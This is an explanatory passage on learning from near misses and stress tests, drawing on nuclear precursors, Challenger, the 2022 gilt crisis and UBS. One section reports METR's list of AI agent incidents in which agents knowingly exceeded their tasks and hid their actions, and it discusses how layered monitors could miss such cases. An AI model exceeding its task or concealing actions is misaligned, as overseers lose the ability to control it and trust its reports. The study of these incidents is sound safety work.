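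Suppose, using invented round numbers, that both diesels would fail in one such storm out of 50, and that both pumps would then fail one time in 100. The probability of this path is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, close to the NRC's figure of 0.00023. Adding the probabilities of the other paths gives the total.

The score is sensitive to assumptions. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the NRC ordered plants to keep portable pumps and generators for emergencies. Without them, Duane Arnold's score would have been about ten times higher, but early data suggested that portable equipment fails more often than permanent equipment. The analyst tried nine alternative assumptions, and six raised the score above 1 in 1,000, the level at which the NRC reports an event to Congress. A score like this can distinguish a serious event from a trivial one, but it is too imprecise to distinguish risks that differ by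 a factor of two.

The analysis also exposed a weakness that a safety review could easily miss. The diesels need cooling water, the pumps that supply it need the diesels, and one storm can threaten both. The NRC's standard model of the plant didn't include the option to bypass a clogged strainer, so the analyst added it. NRC staff then checked eight other plants for the same combination and found the added risk too low to justify immediate orders. In a notice to the industry, NRC (2021) listed features that would reduce the danger, such as a second source of cooling water, but required nothing. NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* lists a formal staff objection to an earlier evaluation of the storm.

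Sometimes a fault matters only because of what else is broken. At South Texas 1, a loose wire left operators unable to open a relief valve by hand for three years. NRC's *Condition Prohibited by Technical Specifications and Potential Loss of Safety Function* (2025) gives the fault a score of 0.56 in a million, below the threshold for a precursor. Fires, which the plant's computer model left out, added about 0.49, and events and faults that overlapped with the broken valve added about 1.4. Together, these additions made the fault a precursor. The plant's other relief valve was also out of service for 36 hours of the one year that the NRC counted. Those hours were 0.4% of the year but produced about 13% of the fault's own score.

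### What the scores miss

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 10 precursors in 2024 and 74 between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. But two of the 74, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the total risk, so a manager who tracked only the number of precursors would learn little about the danger. Precursors caused by failed diesels deserve more attention than the low total. The worst path at Duane Arnold began with failed diesels, and there were 16 such precursors in three years, which ties the program's record, though the ten-year trend is not statistically significant.

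An event tree contains only the sequences that someone has thought of. The NRC partly guards against this by letting reviewers select any event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage. Some events still don't fit the models. Sattison reports that in 1990 the program identified 28 precursors and set aside another 53 events that looked potentially significant but that analysts could not practically score. An organization worried that its threat model is out of date may do better to look at the events it could not score.

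### Three Mile Island

Before 1979, American reactor regulation concentrated on a sudden break in one of the largest cooling pipes. Engineers generally assumed that a plant able to survive that could survive smaller leaks. The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975, calculated the probabilities of many kinds of accident and found that small leaks, ordinary disturbances and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than large pipe breaks. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis criticized the study for understating its uncertainty. But the group also wanted the NRC to apply the study's methods to precursors "as they appear", according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024).

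On 24 September 1977, a relief valve on the *pressurizer* at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. The pressurizer is a tank that keeps a reactor's cooling water under enough pressure not to boil. Water escaped through the valve and the pressure fell. Steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water into the pressurizer, so the level there rose. The operators took the rising level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, and they cut back the emergency supply. The core was unharmed because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes.

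In February 1978 Bert Dunn, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, wrote that operators needed precise instructions about when they could safely stop emergency cooling. Colleagues worried that his instructions might instead cause the system to overfill. Nobody settled the question, and no instruction reached the plants. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility, had also questioned how operators would interpret the pressurizer level during a small leak.

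At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island 2 in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The reactor shut down, and the pressurizer's relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and operators took this to mean that it had closed. They saw the water level in the pressurizer rise and cut back the emergency cooling, as the Davis-Besse operators had. But this reactor had been running near full power, and nobody closed a backup valve for more than two hours. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

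President Carter appointed an independent commission under John Kemeny. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that operators' errors had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, and that poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room had contributed to those errors. It also found that the manufacturer and the NRC had disregarded several earlier warnings that operators needed clear instructions. Relief valves had stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants nine times before, and the company had not told its customers. The commissioners thought that heeding Dunn's warning could have prevented the accident. They called for fundamental changes in the NRC's organization and practices, and above all in its attitudes.

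One commissioner, the nuclear engineer Thomas Pigford, agreed that the industry had given people too little attention compared with equipment. But in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford*, he also warned that the commission's emphasis on this could obscure how well the plant's safety had held up despite the errors.

The NRC then required instruments that show whether a relief valve is really open and how close the cooling water is to boiling. It also required better training and a technical adviser on each shift. New emergency procedures let operators respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, before they had worked out the cause. The NRC set up an office to analyze operating experience, and utilities founded an institute to share theirs.

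The first precursor report, in 1982, covered 1969 to 1979. Analysts reviewed about 19,400 event reports, found 169 precursors and estimated severe core damage at 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study had put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. NRC later acknowledged that the new figure was controversial because it was so high. It included Three Mile Island, a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant and a 1978 loss of instruments at Rancho Seco. For 1980 and 1981, analysts found 58 precursors but estimated a rate about fourteen times lower. Sattison attributes the drop partly to more reliable systems and added protection, but cautions against reading long-term trends into the program's reports because its methods kept changing.

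A precursor program might not have prevented the accident. The NRC rates the stuck valve at Davis-Besse at 1 in 1,000. It lists 15 events from 1977 and 1978 at that level or above, and 11 of them scored higher. A regulator working down from the highest score might not have reached Davis-Besse in time. The event was valuable because its operators had misread their instruments in a way that others would repeat. A single probability doesn't convey that, so someone has to read what people saw and did.

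### Why near misses reassure people

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge a lucky escape. Students, NASA staff and space contractors read about a manager who was short of time, skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. Each participant read one of three endings: the spacecraft worked, the flaw caused trouble but a lucky alignment with the sun saved the mission, or the flaw caused the mission to fail. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and lower after the failure, even though the manager's decisions were the same in all three versions.

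In another experiment, participants decided whether a simulated Mars rover should drive on through bad weather. All received the same estimate of the chance of damage, but those who also knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. These choices were hypothetical, and people with their own careers or lives at stake may be more careful. In later work on hurricanes with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people took fewer precautions when a near miss looked like a disaster that had not happened, and more when it looked like one that had almost happened.

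Each safe run is evidence that a system is safe, so some reassurance is rational, but it is a mistake to ignore the other evidence from the run. Suppose an engineer thinks a rocket's design is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound design damages its seals on 5% of flights and a flawed one on 50%, and one damaged seal in ten destroys the rocket. If she considers only that the rocket returned, the probability that the design is sound rises from 50% to 51%, but if she also considers that it returned with a damaged seal, the probability falls to 9%.

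The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had found damaged rings after earlier flights, starting with the second shuttle mission in 1981. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decisions to keep flying in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that the people involved had mostly followed the rules. Each time damage appeared, engineers analyzed it, concluded that the safety margin was still sufficient, and classified it as an acceptable risk. They then treated that damage as normal when they judged the next flight. Vaughan called this process *normalization of deviance*.

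The sociologist Charles Perrow objected, in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, that Vaughan uses culture to explain what should be explained by power. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against flying in the cold, and their own managers overruled them, so the risk had not become normal to everyone. Another problem is that Vaughan studied a program that ended in disaster, while engineers on any complicated machine have to accept some anomalies. Her account explains how a bad decision can look reasonable to the people making it, but it can't show how often accepting an anomaly turns out badly.

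The shuttle engineers could have learned more from their near misses by comparing them with uneventful flights. Before the launch, they looked mainly at the temperatures of flights with damaged rings and saw no clear pattern. The presidential commission on the accident also included the flights without damage. Rings showed heat damage on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, and on all 4 flights at 63°F or colder. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the evidence for a temperature effect, because the commission chose the temperature cutoff after seeing the data.

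### Texas City

A safety metric can also omit near misses. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid erupted from a vent stack and the vapor exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The refinery's personal-injury rate, which did not count near misses, had been improving. A panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken low injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe.

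Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls and cuts. Helmets and handrails reduce these injuries but do nothing about a faulty level gauge. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, counted eight earlier serious incidents involving the same vent system between 1994 and 2004. A vapor cloud that drifts away without igniting injures nobody, so it doesn't affect the injury rate.

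In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, published a standard for counting leaks by size and recording each time a plant came close enough to danger to need its safety systems. This gives managers a separate measure of explosion risk. But a plant may record more of these events only because it has become better at noticing them.

### Near misses with AI agents

AI developers have begun to collect near misses of their own. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a pilot assessment of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed the risk of a *rogue deployment*, in which agents operate outside their developer's control. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May 2026 with a collection of 44 incidents.

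METR collected AI agent incidents from public documents, private reports by companies, and cheating in its own tests, according to its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026). It scored each incident on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and on what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), 25 incidents involve both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. METR has kept the list open for new cases.

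Like Anthropic's misuse cases, these incidents show that the behavior happens but not how often, because nobody has published how many tasks the agents performed. The rate would be about 1 in 230 if the 44 incidents came from 10,000 tasks, but about 1 in 2.3 million if they came from 100 million. Readers can't use the count to rank the companies either, because the company that monitors its agents most closely may find the most incidents. If next year's list is twice as long, agents may have become worse behaved, or companies may have used them twice as much.

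The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, added 109 incidents between February and April 2026. Some of them happened earlier (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), so the count doesn't measure how many incidents occurred in those months.

METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could catch every incident on the list. This is encouraging for the listed incidents but weaker evidence about incidents in general, because an agent that hid its actions well would be unlikely to be listed.

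A closer equivalent of the NRC's program would need fixed rules for what companies must report, a count of agent tasks, and an event tree. METR has taken a step toward an event tree by marking the incidents that came closest in severity to a minimal rogue deployment, but it has not assigned probabilities to the further failures that would have been needed.

Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions and a company has three safeguards left. The automated monitor misses one such case in 10, a human reviewer misses one in 5, and the access controls fail one time in 20. If the safeguards are independent, the near miss scores 1 in 1,000. But if the reviewer looks only at cases the monitor has flagged, she will miss everything the monitor misses, and the score rises to 1 in 200. Duane Arnold's diesels and water pumps had the same kind of dependence. The NRC's analysts can draw on decades of data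 on equipment failures, whereas an AI company may have to re-estimate its failure rates each time it deploys a new model.

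## Stress tests, red teams and stated assumptions

Loss records and near misses help only after something has gone wrong. An organization can notice a change in risk earlier by writing down its plan's assumptions, watching for signs that they are no longer true, and working out what would happen if they failed.

### Listing a plan's assumptions

RAND developed a method for this while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead, at a time when the Soviet bloc was collapsing and current trends were a poor guide. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide the work into five steps:

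1. List the important assumptions, meaning those that would force significant changes to the plan if they were false.
2. Mark the vulnerable ones, which a plausible event could overturn within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose *signposts*, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less secure.
4. Choose *shaping actions*, which help to keep an assumption true.
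5. Choose *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, which shares the report's title, applies the steps to a dinner on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes dry weather, so a forecast of rain that morning is a signpost. It also assumes the car will start. Taking an unreliable car to the garage is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow the neighbor's is a hedging action.

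A signpost becomes a *tripwire* when an organization agrees in advance that people must review the threat model if the signpost appears.

Dewar and colleagues describe how Royal Dutch/Shell used signposts when it was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic. The plan assumed that gas prices would not fall, which depended on an informal agreement among European countries to buy no more than 35% of their oil and gas from the Soviet Union. That agreement might not survive a thaw in relations, so Shell's planners identified people who might lead a Soviet opening to the West, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. The story comes from a book on strategic planning that retold a success, so it doesn't show how many of Shell's other signposts turned out to be useless.

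Clear signposts can be hard to find. The Army assumed it would remain the main force keeping the peace around the world. If the United Nations sent troops to one conflict, that would be weak evidence against the assumption, and a workshop found no single event that would settle the question. In such cases planners have to add up small pieces of evidence, much as a cumulative-sum chart does for incidents.

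Unstated assumptions are even harder to deal with. The RAND team found 23 assumptions behind a draft of Army doctrine, eight of which appeared nowhere in the documents. One was that the United States would at least roughly match any enemy in long-range weapons. In late 2000, Dewar's colleagues told a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished. Dewar also warns that the assumptions behind a successful plan can become so routine that nobody thinks to question them.

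There is little evidence that the method works. Dewar concedes that the surprises it has prevented are hard to count. The 1993 report evaluates the method mainly by whether planners find it useful, but they can find it useful and still miss the assumption that matters.

### Safety claims that can fail in use

Engineers who work on self-driving vehicles tie measurements to assumptions more strictly. They write a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to use. The safety standard UL 4600 also requires *safety performance indicators*. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold to test a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds, and the engineers have to change the vehicle or the argument.

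Koopman (2021) gives the example of a claim that a vehicle avoids pedestrians. It rests on three smaller claims: that the vehicle detects pedestrians, steers around them, and stops if it can't. Suppose the safety case says that the vehicle detects no more than 1 pedestrian in 10,000 too late. If that is true, a fleet that passes 30,000 pedestrians should average at most three late detections, and the chance of nine or more would be about 1 in 260. If reviewers find nine, the company knows that the claim is almost certainly false, even if the vehicles have hit nobody.

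The measurement has to be independent of the detector, though. A vehicle can't count pedestrians it failed to detect, so the company needs a separate sensor or people who review recordings.

### How leverage forces pension funds to sell

Many British employers have promised their staff pensions that will run for decades. When long-term interest rates fall, a pension scheme needs more money today to cover those promises. Schemes protect themselves through *liability-driven investment* (LDI), which means holding long-dated government bonds, or *gilts*, that gain value when rates fall. Many schemes also borrow through LDI funds to buy more gilts, so that they have money left to invest in shares. British schemes had more than £1 trillion in LDI strategies in 2022, according to Cunliffe (2022), a letter to Parliament from the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability.

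A bond's price falls when its *yield*, the return that buyers demand, rises. A bond's *duration* is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when the yield rises by one percentage point, or 100 *basis points*. *Leverage* is the value of a fund's gilts divided by its own capital, the cushion that absorbs losses. The cushion runs out when:

**rise in yield = 1 / (leverage × duration)**

Suppose a fund owns £100m of gilts with a duration of 20 and borrowed half the money to buy them. Its leverage is 2, so it fails if yields rise by 1/(2 × 20), or 250 basis points. With leverage of 4, it would fail at 125 basis points.

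| Rise in yield (basis points) | Gilts | Cushion | Leverage | Sales needed to return to leverage of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100m | £50m | 2.0 | none |
| 100 | £80m | £30m | 2.7 | £20m |
| 160 | £68m | £18m | 3.8 | £32m |
| 250 | £50m | £0 | – | too late |

After a rise in yields of 160 basis points, this fund would have to sell almost half of its remaining gilts to get back to its original leverage, unless the pension scheme sent it £16m to repay debt. The straight-line formula slightly exaggerates the losses from large rises, but the fund would still face the same problem.

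The scheme may be better off after the rise, as Cunliffe pointed out, because its pension promises fall in value by more than its assets do. But it still has to find the cash within days.

### A test that stopped at 100 basis points

A *stress test* calculates what a specified shock would do to an organization or a system. Wilkins (2024) writes that in the late 2010s several international bodies assessed the danger of rapid interest-rate rises, and that the Bank of England included a rise in its bank stress tests from 2017.

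The Bank of England (2018) tested 103 pension funds, insurers, investment funds and hedge funds with about £1.8 trillion in assets. It calculated how much cash or collateral they would owe on interest-rate derivatives if rates rose instantly by 25, 50 or 100 basis points. Some would have fallen short, by a total of £0.16bn, £0.43bn and £1.43bn respectively. The largest shortfall was 9% of the total owed. The Bank concluded that there appeared to be "no major systemic vulnerability" from these demands.

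It stopped at 100 because the 10-year rate it checked had not risen that far in any week since 1990. But the shortfall had more than tripled when the shock doubled from 50 to 100, which was a good reason to try 150.

The Bank called its analysis partial and listed its omissions, including demands for more collateral on *repo* loans, in which a fund borrows cash against its gilts. The same report showed that pension funds had more of this borrowing than any other group outside the banks. According to the Central Bank of Ireland, a yield shock would now create much larger collateral demands from repo than from derivatives at LDI funds based in Ireland. If that was also true in 2018, the test covered the smaller source of demands, derivatives.

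The British government announced its "mini-budget" on 23 September 2022. Cunliffe reported that the 30-year gilt yield rose by 160 basis points in just a few days. He later told MPs that it rose by 130 basis points over three to four working days, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Before that week, the largest one-day rise since 2000 had been 29 basis points. The yield then rose by more than 35 basis points on two separate days.

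By Monday 26 September, fund managers were warning the Bank that they might have to sell at least £50bn of long-dated gilts in a market that usually traded £12bn a day. On Tuesday evening they said that multiple funds would probably run out of capital and start winding up the next morning. The banks that had lent to those funds would then probably have sold the gilts they held as collateral, pushing prices down further and causing more funds to fail.

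The Bank announced on Wednesday that it would buy up to £5bn of long-dated gilts a day until 14 October. The 30-year yield fell by more than 100 basis points that day. In the first six auctions the Bank bought only £3.7bn of the £10.4bn that investors offered, which suggests that much of the effect came from its promise to buy. The purchases gave funds time to raise money or reduce their borrowing in an orderly way.

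The 2018 test was also out of date by then. The Central Bank of Ireland has since estimated the *yield buffer* of Irish-based LDI funds, the rise in yields that would reduce a fund's value to zero. The median fell from about 325 basis points at the end of 2021 to 225 in June 2022, because managers let leverage rise as gilt prices fell. The median fund would still have survived a test at 100 or 160 basis points. The selling came mainly from weaker funds. Funds with more than one pension scheme as investors sold almost twice as much as those with only one, partly because it takes longer to collect cash from many small schemes.

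### Starting from failure

A *reverse stress test* starts with a failure and works backward to what would cause it, whereas an ordinary stress test starts with a shock and calculates the damage. The formula for the LDI fund is a reverse stress test in its simplest form. The Pensions Regulator's *Using leveraged liability-driven investment* (2023) similarly recommends that trustees, who run pension schemes, calculate how far the market would have to move before their scheme ran out of assets set aside to support its LDI fund.

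The fund in the table survives an ordinary test at 100 basis points with £30m, and a reverse test shows that it fails at 250. Trustees can compare that 250-point threshold with every later move in the market, and it doesn't depend on anyone having picked the right shock.

Someone still has to decide whether the failure is plausible, and the best way is to ask what could push yields that far. An official who learned in 2018 that some funds would fail if yields rose by 130 basis points could have dismissed the result because yields had never risen by even 100 in a week. But suppose, for illustration, that every 10-point rise forces funds to sell enough gilts to push yields up by another 5. An outside shock of 80 points then adds 40, which adds 20, and so on until the total reaches 160. A test of one fund at a time would use only the first 80 points and find no problem. If every 10 points added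 another 10 or more, yields would keep rising until an outside buyer stepped in, as the Bank of England did.

The Bank later ran a system-wide exercise that, for the first time, included institutions other than banks. It found that pension schemes had become much more resilient, according to Actuarial Post's *BoE scenario shows improved resilience of pension funds*.

### From an assumption to an action

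In March 2023 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds be able to withstand a yield rise of at least 250 basis points. The Bank's *Bank staff paper* (2023) explains that about 170 of these cover a five-day rise that staff would expect once in 100 years, and the other 80 leave the fund enough to keep operating while its investors send more money. Ireland has required a minimum of 300 since July 2024.

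The 170 basis points is close to the rise in yields in September 2022, so the standard protects well against a repeat. A larger shock is harder to rule out, because a once-in-a-century event has about a 10% chance of happening in any decade and the daily yield record that Cunliffe cited begins only in 2000. The staff paper also says funds should consider longer crises and ones in which short-term and long-term rates move differently.

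The Pensions Regulator adopted the 250 basis point minimum and asks for a further buffer for everyday movements. Its example adds 100 basis points, for a total of 350. A fund holding £100m of gilts with a duration of 20 loses £0.2m for each basis point that yields rise, so it would need a cushion of £70m and could borrow only £30m.

The minimum assumes that a pension scheme can top up its fund within five days. Here is how the trustees of an imaginary scheme could turn that assumption into an action:

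| Step | What the trustees decide |
|---|---|
| Assumption | We can get cash to the fund within five working days. |
| Why it matters | Otherwise the fund may have to sell gilts while prices are falling. |
| How it could fail | A trustee is away, or the asset we plan to sell trades only once a week. |
| Signpost | The time taken in a rehearsal every six months |
| Tripwire | Any rehearsal that takes more than five working days |
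| Shaping action | Authorize the fund manager to sell a named asset without waiting for us. |
| Hedging action | Hold a larger buffer until a rehearsal succeeds. |

Suppose a rehearsal takes nine days rather than five. If daily yield changes are independent, the typical move grows with the square root of time, so the minimum of 250 basis points becomes 250 × √(9/5), or about 335. The extra 85 basis points tie up £17m, which gives the trustees a reason to fix the delay quickly. Even 335 may be too low, because daily changes are not independent in a crisis. In September 2022, large rises followed one another within days.

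The agreed action also has to be possible in the conditions that trigger it. A rule that made every fund refill its buffer immediately would cause the forced selling it was meant to prevent. The Irish rule therefore lets a fund's monthly average fall below 300 in one month out of four. When gilt yields rose sharply in early 2026, the share of Irish-based funds with buffers between 300 and 350 went from almost zero in February to 20% in April, but no fund had yet used the exception.

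### A red team for DNA screening

Stress tests work better for markets than for adversaries who look for gaps. For adversaries, organizations use a *red team*, a group of people or software assigned to find ways the controls fail.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order encodes a dangerous protein. The summary on *The Paraphrase Project* explains that this software looks for similarity to known dangers and was not necessarily designed to recognize engineered versions. EINSTEIN depended on the same assumption, that new threats would resemble old ones. AI protein-design tools have made this assumption less reliable because they can make large changes to a protein's sequence that are intended to preserve its function.

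A team led by Microsoft researchers tested the assumption and published the results in *Science* in October 2025. They used open-source AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins on a computer and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. Thousands went undetected, according to Microsoft's page on *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025).

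The researchers then worked with the software's suppliers on an update and published after the suppliers had deployed it, so the study didn't publicize an unpatched weakness. Fixing software before publication is easier when a few suppliers can install the update than when thousands of organizations each have to do it. In a second trial, the updated systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, Donlon reports. That figure excludes less dangerous variants, so it can't be compared directly with the thousands missed in the first trial.

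The study showed that the screening software had a gap, but it is weaker evidence of how much danger the gap created, because the variants were computer predictions and Donlon notes that nobody knows how the proteins would perform in reality. The remaining 3% matters more if someone can keep trying, so a company needs to notice repeated suspicious orders as well as block each one.

The update still starts from known proteins. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert said that predicting dangerous proteins that do not exist yet is a significant future challenge. A red team's result can also become outdated as design tools improve, much as tests of AI capabilities do as models improve.

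### Who sets the scope and who owns the result

Testers often inherit the assumptions of whoever hired them. Dewar and colleagues describe *directed* assumptions, such as an instruction to assume that NATO will still exist in 15 years, and *suppressed* assumptions, which people recognize but leave unsaid. The Army's doctrine took for granted that there would still be a separate Army, an assumption that an Army planner cannot easily question.

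RAND's remedy was to ask people outside the organization what might change. In one exercise, participants imagined waking after a 30-year sleep and had to guess the Army's new role. They could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, and their choice of questions revealed which changes they thought possible. But the participants were only partly outsiders, since they all worked at RAND and almost half were serving officers on assignment there.

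People also negotiate the scope of a test, for good reasons and bad. Nobody can examine 2,000 assumptions. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to shorten the list only with their leaders' agreement, and reluctantly even then. They note that planners might once have dropped the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe as too unlikely. Managers can also change a test's assumptions after seeing a bad result, as managers at Silicon Valley Bank did before the bank failed in 2023.

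Someone with the power to act on a test's result needs to be responsible for doing so. In 2018 the Bank of England called for closer monitoring of leverage outside the banks, and it worked with the Pensions Regulator on a survey of pension schemes the following year. But the Bank did not regulate the schemes, or the managers and funds that ran their liability-driven investment (LDI). Two other British regulators shared responsibility for the schemes and managers, and most of the funds were based abroad. In November 2022, after the gilt market crisis, the Irish and Luxembourg authorities told LDI funds to hold buffers of 300 to 400 basis points.

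The Bank now faces a similar problem with hedge funds, which also borrow against gilts. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports that LDI funds held up well that month, after war in the Middle East pushed up yields. Hedge funds cut their gilt repo borrowing by £19bn but still owed £74bn, and their retreat amplified the rise in yields. In October, deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that hedge funds are increasingly replacing insurers and pension funds as holders of government bonds, as *Bank of England’s Breeden Warned Hedge Funds’ Growing Bond-Market Role Raises Spillover* (2026) reports.

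This time officials have identified the danger before a crisis. The Bank is considering minimum collateral requirements for gilt repo and plans to publish its preferred measures in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England considers new safeguards for gilt repo market* (2026). The 250-point minimum applies to pension schemes' LDI arrangements but not to hedge funds.

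## Warnings that were seen but did not change the plan

An employee who spots a danger usually cannot stop the work alone. The warning has to reach someone with the authority to stop the work or change the plan, a step called *escalation*. The best evidence of where escalation breaks down comes from post-mortems, the written investigations that follow a failure. Investigators found that staff at a Swiss bank, an American bank regulator and an AI developer had seen part of the danger well before the damage occurred.

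### Nearly riskless securities at UBS

The Swiss bank UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, mostly on securities tied to American mortgages. About half of that, $21.7 billion, came from securities the bank had considered virtually risk-free. UBS investigated what had gone wrong and published a summary for its shareholders in April 2008. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirms the causes UBS identified and also reports on the regulator's own inquiries at the bank.

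The securities were the top layers of *collateralized debt obligations* (CDOs). To make a CDO, a bank pools other securities and divides the pool into layers. The pools in this case held mostly securities backed by *subprime* mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). The bottom layer takes the first losses, and the top layer, called *super-senior*, takes the last. Rating agencies gave the top layer their highest grade, AAA.

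That grade did not show how suddenly the top layer could fail. As an invented example, suppose each security in the pool loses nothing until losses on its mortgages reach 5%, and loses everything once they reach 8%. Suppose also that the CDO's lower layers absorb the first 40% of the pool's losses.

| Losses on the mortgages | Losses on the pool | Losses on the super-senior layer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
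| 6.2% | 40% | 0% |
| 7.1% | 70% | 50% |
| 8% | 100% | 100% |

In this example, a rise of less than two percentage points in mortgage losses makes a previously untouched top layer worthless. Real pools were more varied, so their securities would not all have failed at once, but a national fall in house prices could hurt most of them together.

UBS relied heavily on *value at risk* (VaR), which uses past prices to estimate the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as one day in 100. Because the bank trusted the AAA rating, it treated super-senior CDOs as adding nothing to VaR, and they dropped out of key internal risk reports. Senior managers also saw only net positions, so a holding that a trading desk had hedged disappeared from their totals, even when the hedge covered only the first 2–4% of losses. If a $10 billion holding with a 3% hedge lost 40% of its value, the hedge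 would pay $300 million and the bank would lose the other $3.7 billion.

Most UBS business lines had no limit on the face value of their holdings. By the time the crisis began, the bank had kept about $50 billion of super-senior CDOs.

Several groups at UBS had information that should have raised doubts. The bank's research analysts published evidence that the subprime market was getting worse, and from early 2007 they questioned whether models could value these securities properly. They also gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" Meanwhile, the bank's CDO and mortgage teams were asking for higher risk limits, according to Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management*.

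Internal auditors came closer to the actual problem. While a group risk committee was discussing losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, a UBS investment unit, the auditors mentioned that an AAA rating on a CDO did not mean the same thing as one on other debt. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that anyone followed this up. The committee was right to ask for a detailed analysis of whether the investment bank had similar exposures, but the request did not cap the desk's holdings, and the analysis arrived only after the crisis had begun.

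UBS had only partial warnings. Its analysts did not expect AAA securities to suffer, so they never warned about the ones that did the most damage. The risk controllers trusted measures that left out the danger, and the regulator found no evidence that they had recognized it and deliberately ignored it. A full warning would have combined the analysts' view of mortgages, the auditors' point about ratings and the desk's total holdings, but nobody gave senior managers a concise overview of the bank's total subprime position.

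UBS later removed its US mortgage exposures from VaR, saying the measure was unsuitable for positions that are hard to sell. This cut the bank's reported VaR from SFr665 million to SFr306 million, according to Risk.net's *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*. Losses had exceeded VaR on 11 days in the first quarter of 2008. Losses should exceed a 99% daily VaR on less than one day a quarter on average.

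### What separated the better-performing banks

Regulators wanted to know why some of UBS's competitors had done better. Seven agencies from France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States sent questionnaires to eleven large banks and securities firms and met their senior managers in November 2007. As the Senior Supervisors Group, they published the comparison in *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008).

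Almost all of the firms' senior managers were discussing the changes in the market by the first half of 2007. At some firms, staff had raised concerns with senior managers as early as the summer of 2006. This gave those firms up to a year to sell or hedge their riskiest holdings at a reasonable cost.

The supervisors identified four practices that tended to separate the firms:

- **Sharing information across the firm.** Some firms that avoided large losses used default rates from their consumer-lending businesses to decide how much CDO risk to take.
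- **Valuing securities independently.** Better performers doubted the rating agencies and built their own expertise. After the turmoil began, they were more likely to sell a small part of a holding to find out what it was worth.
- **Charging desks for the funding risks they created.** At UBS, by contrast, every business line borrowed from the bank on the same favorable terms until the summer of 2007.
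- **Using several measures of risk.** Managers at better-performing firms looked at some combination of gross positions, net positions, profits and losses, and scenarios whose assumptions they could change quickly.

At weaker firms, layers of management sometimes delayed or distorted information on its way up. Business lines also kept useful information to themselves. Some managers knew that lending standards were slipping while colleagues elsewhere in the firm kept buying the resulting loans.

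These findings are useful but less certain than they sound, partly because everyone involved already knew which firms had lost money. Managers might remember a long argument as healthy debate if their firm did well, and as delay if it lost money. Some firms also recognized the risk and chose to accept it. If one of them then lost money, its results alone would look the same as those of a firm that hadn't noticed the risk.

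With only eleven firms, chance can produce a convincing pattern too. Suppose five of the eleven did well, and five used some irrelevant practice. The chance that at least four of the five firms using the practice also did well is 31 in 462, or about 7%. An investigator who checked 30 such practices would find, on average, about two that matched success this closely.

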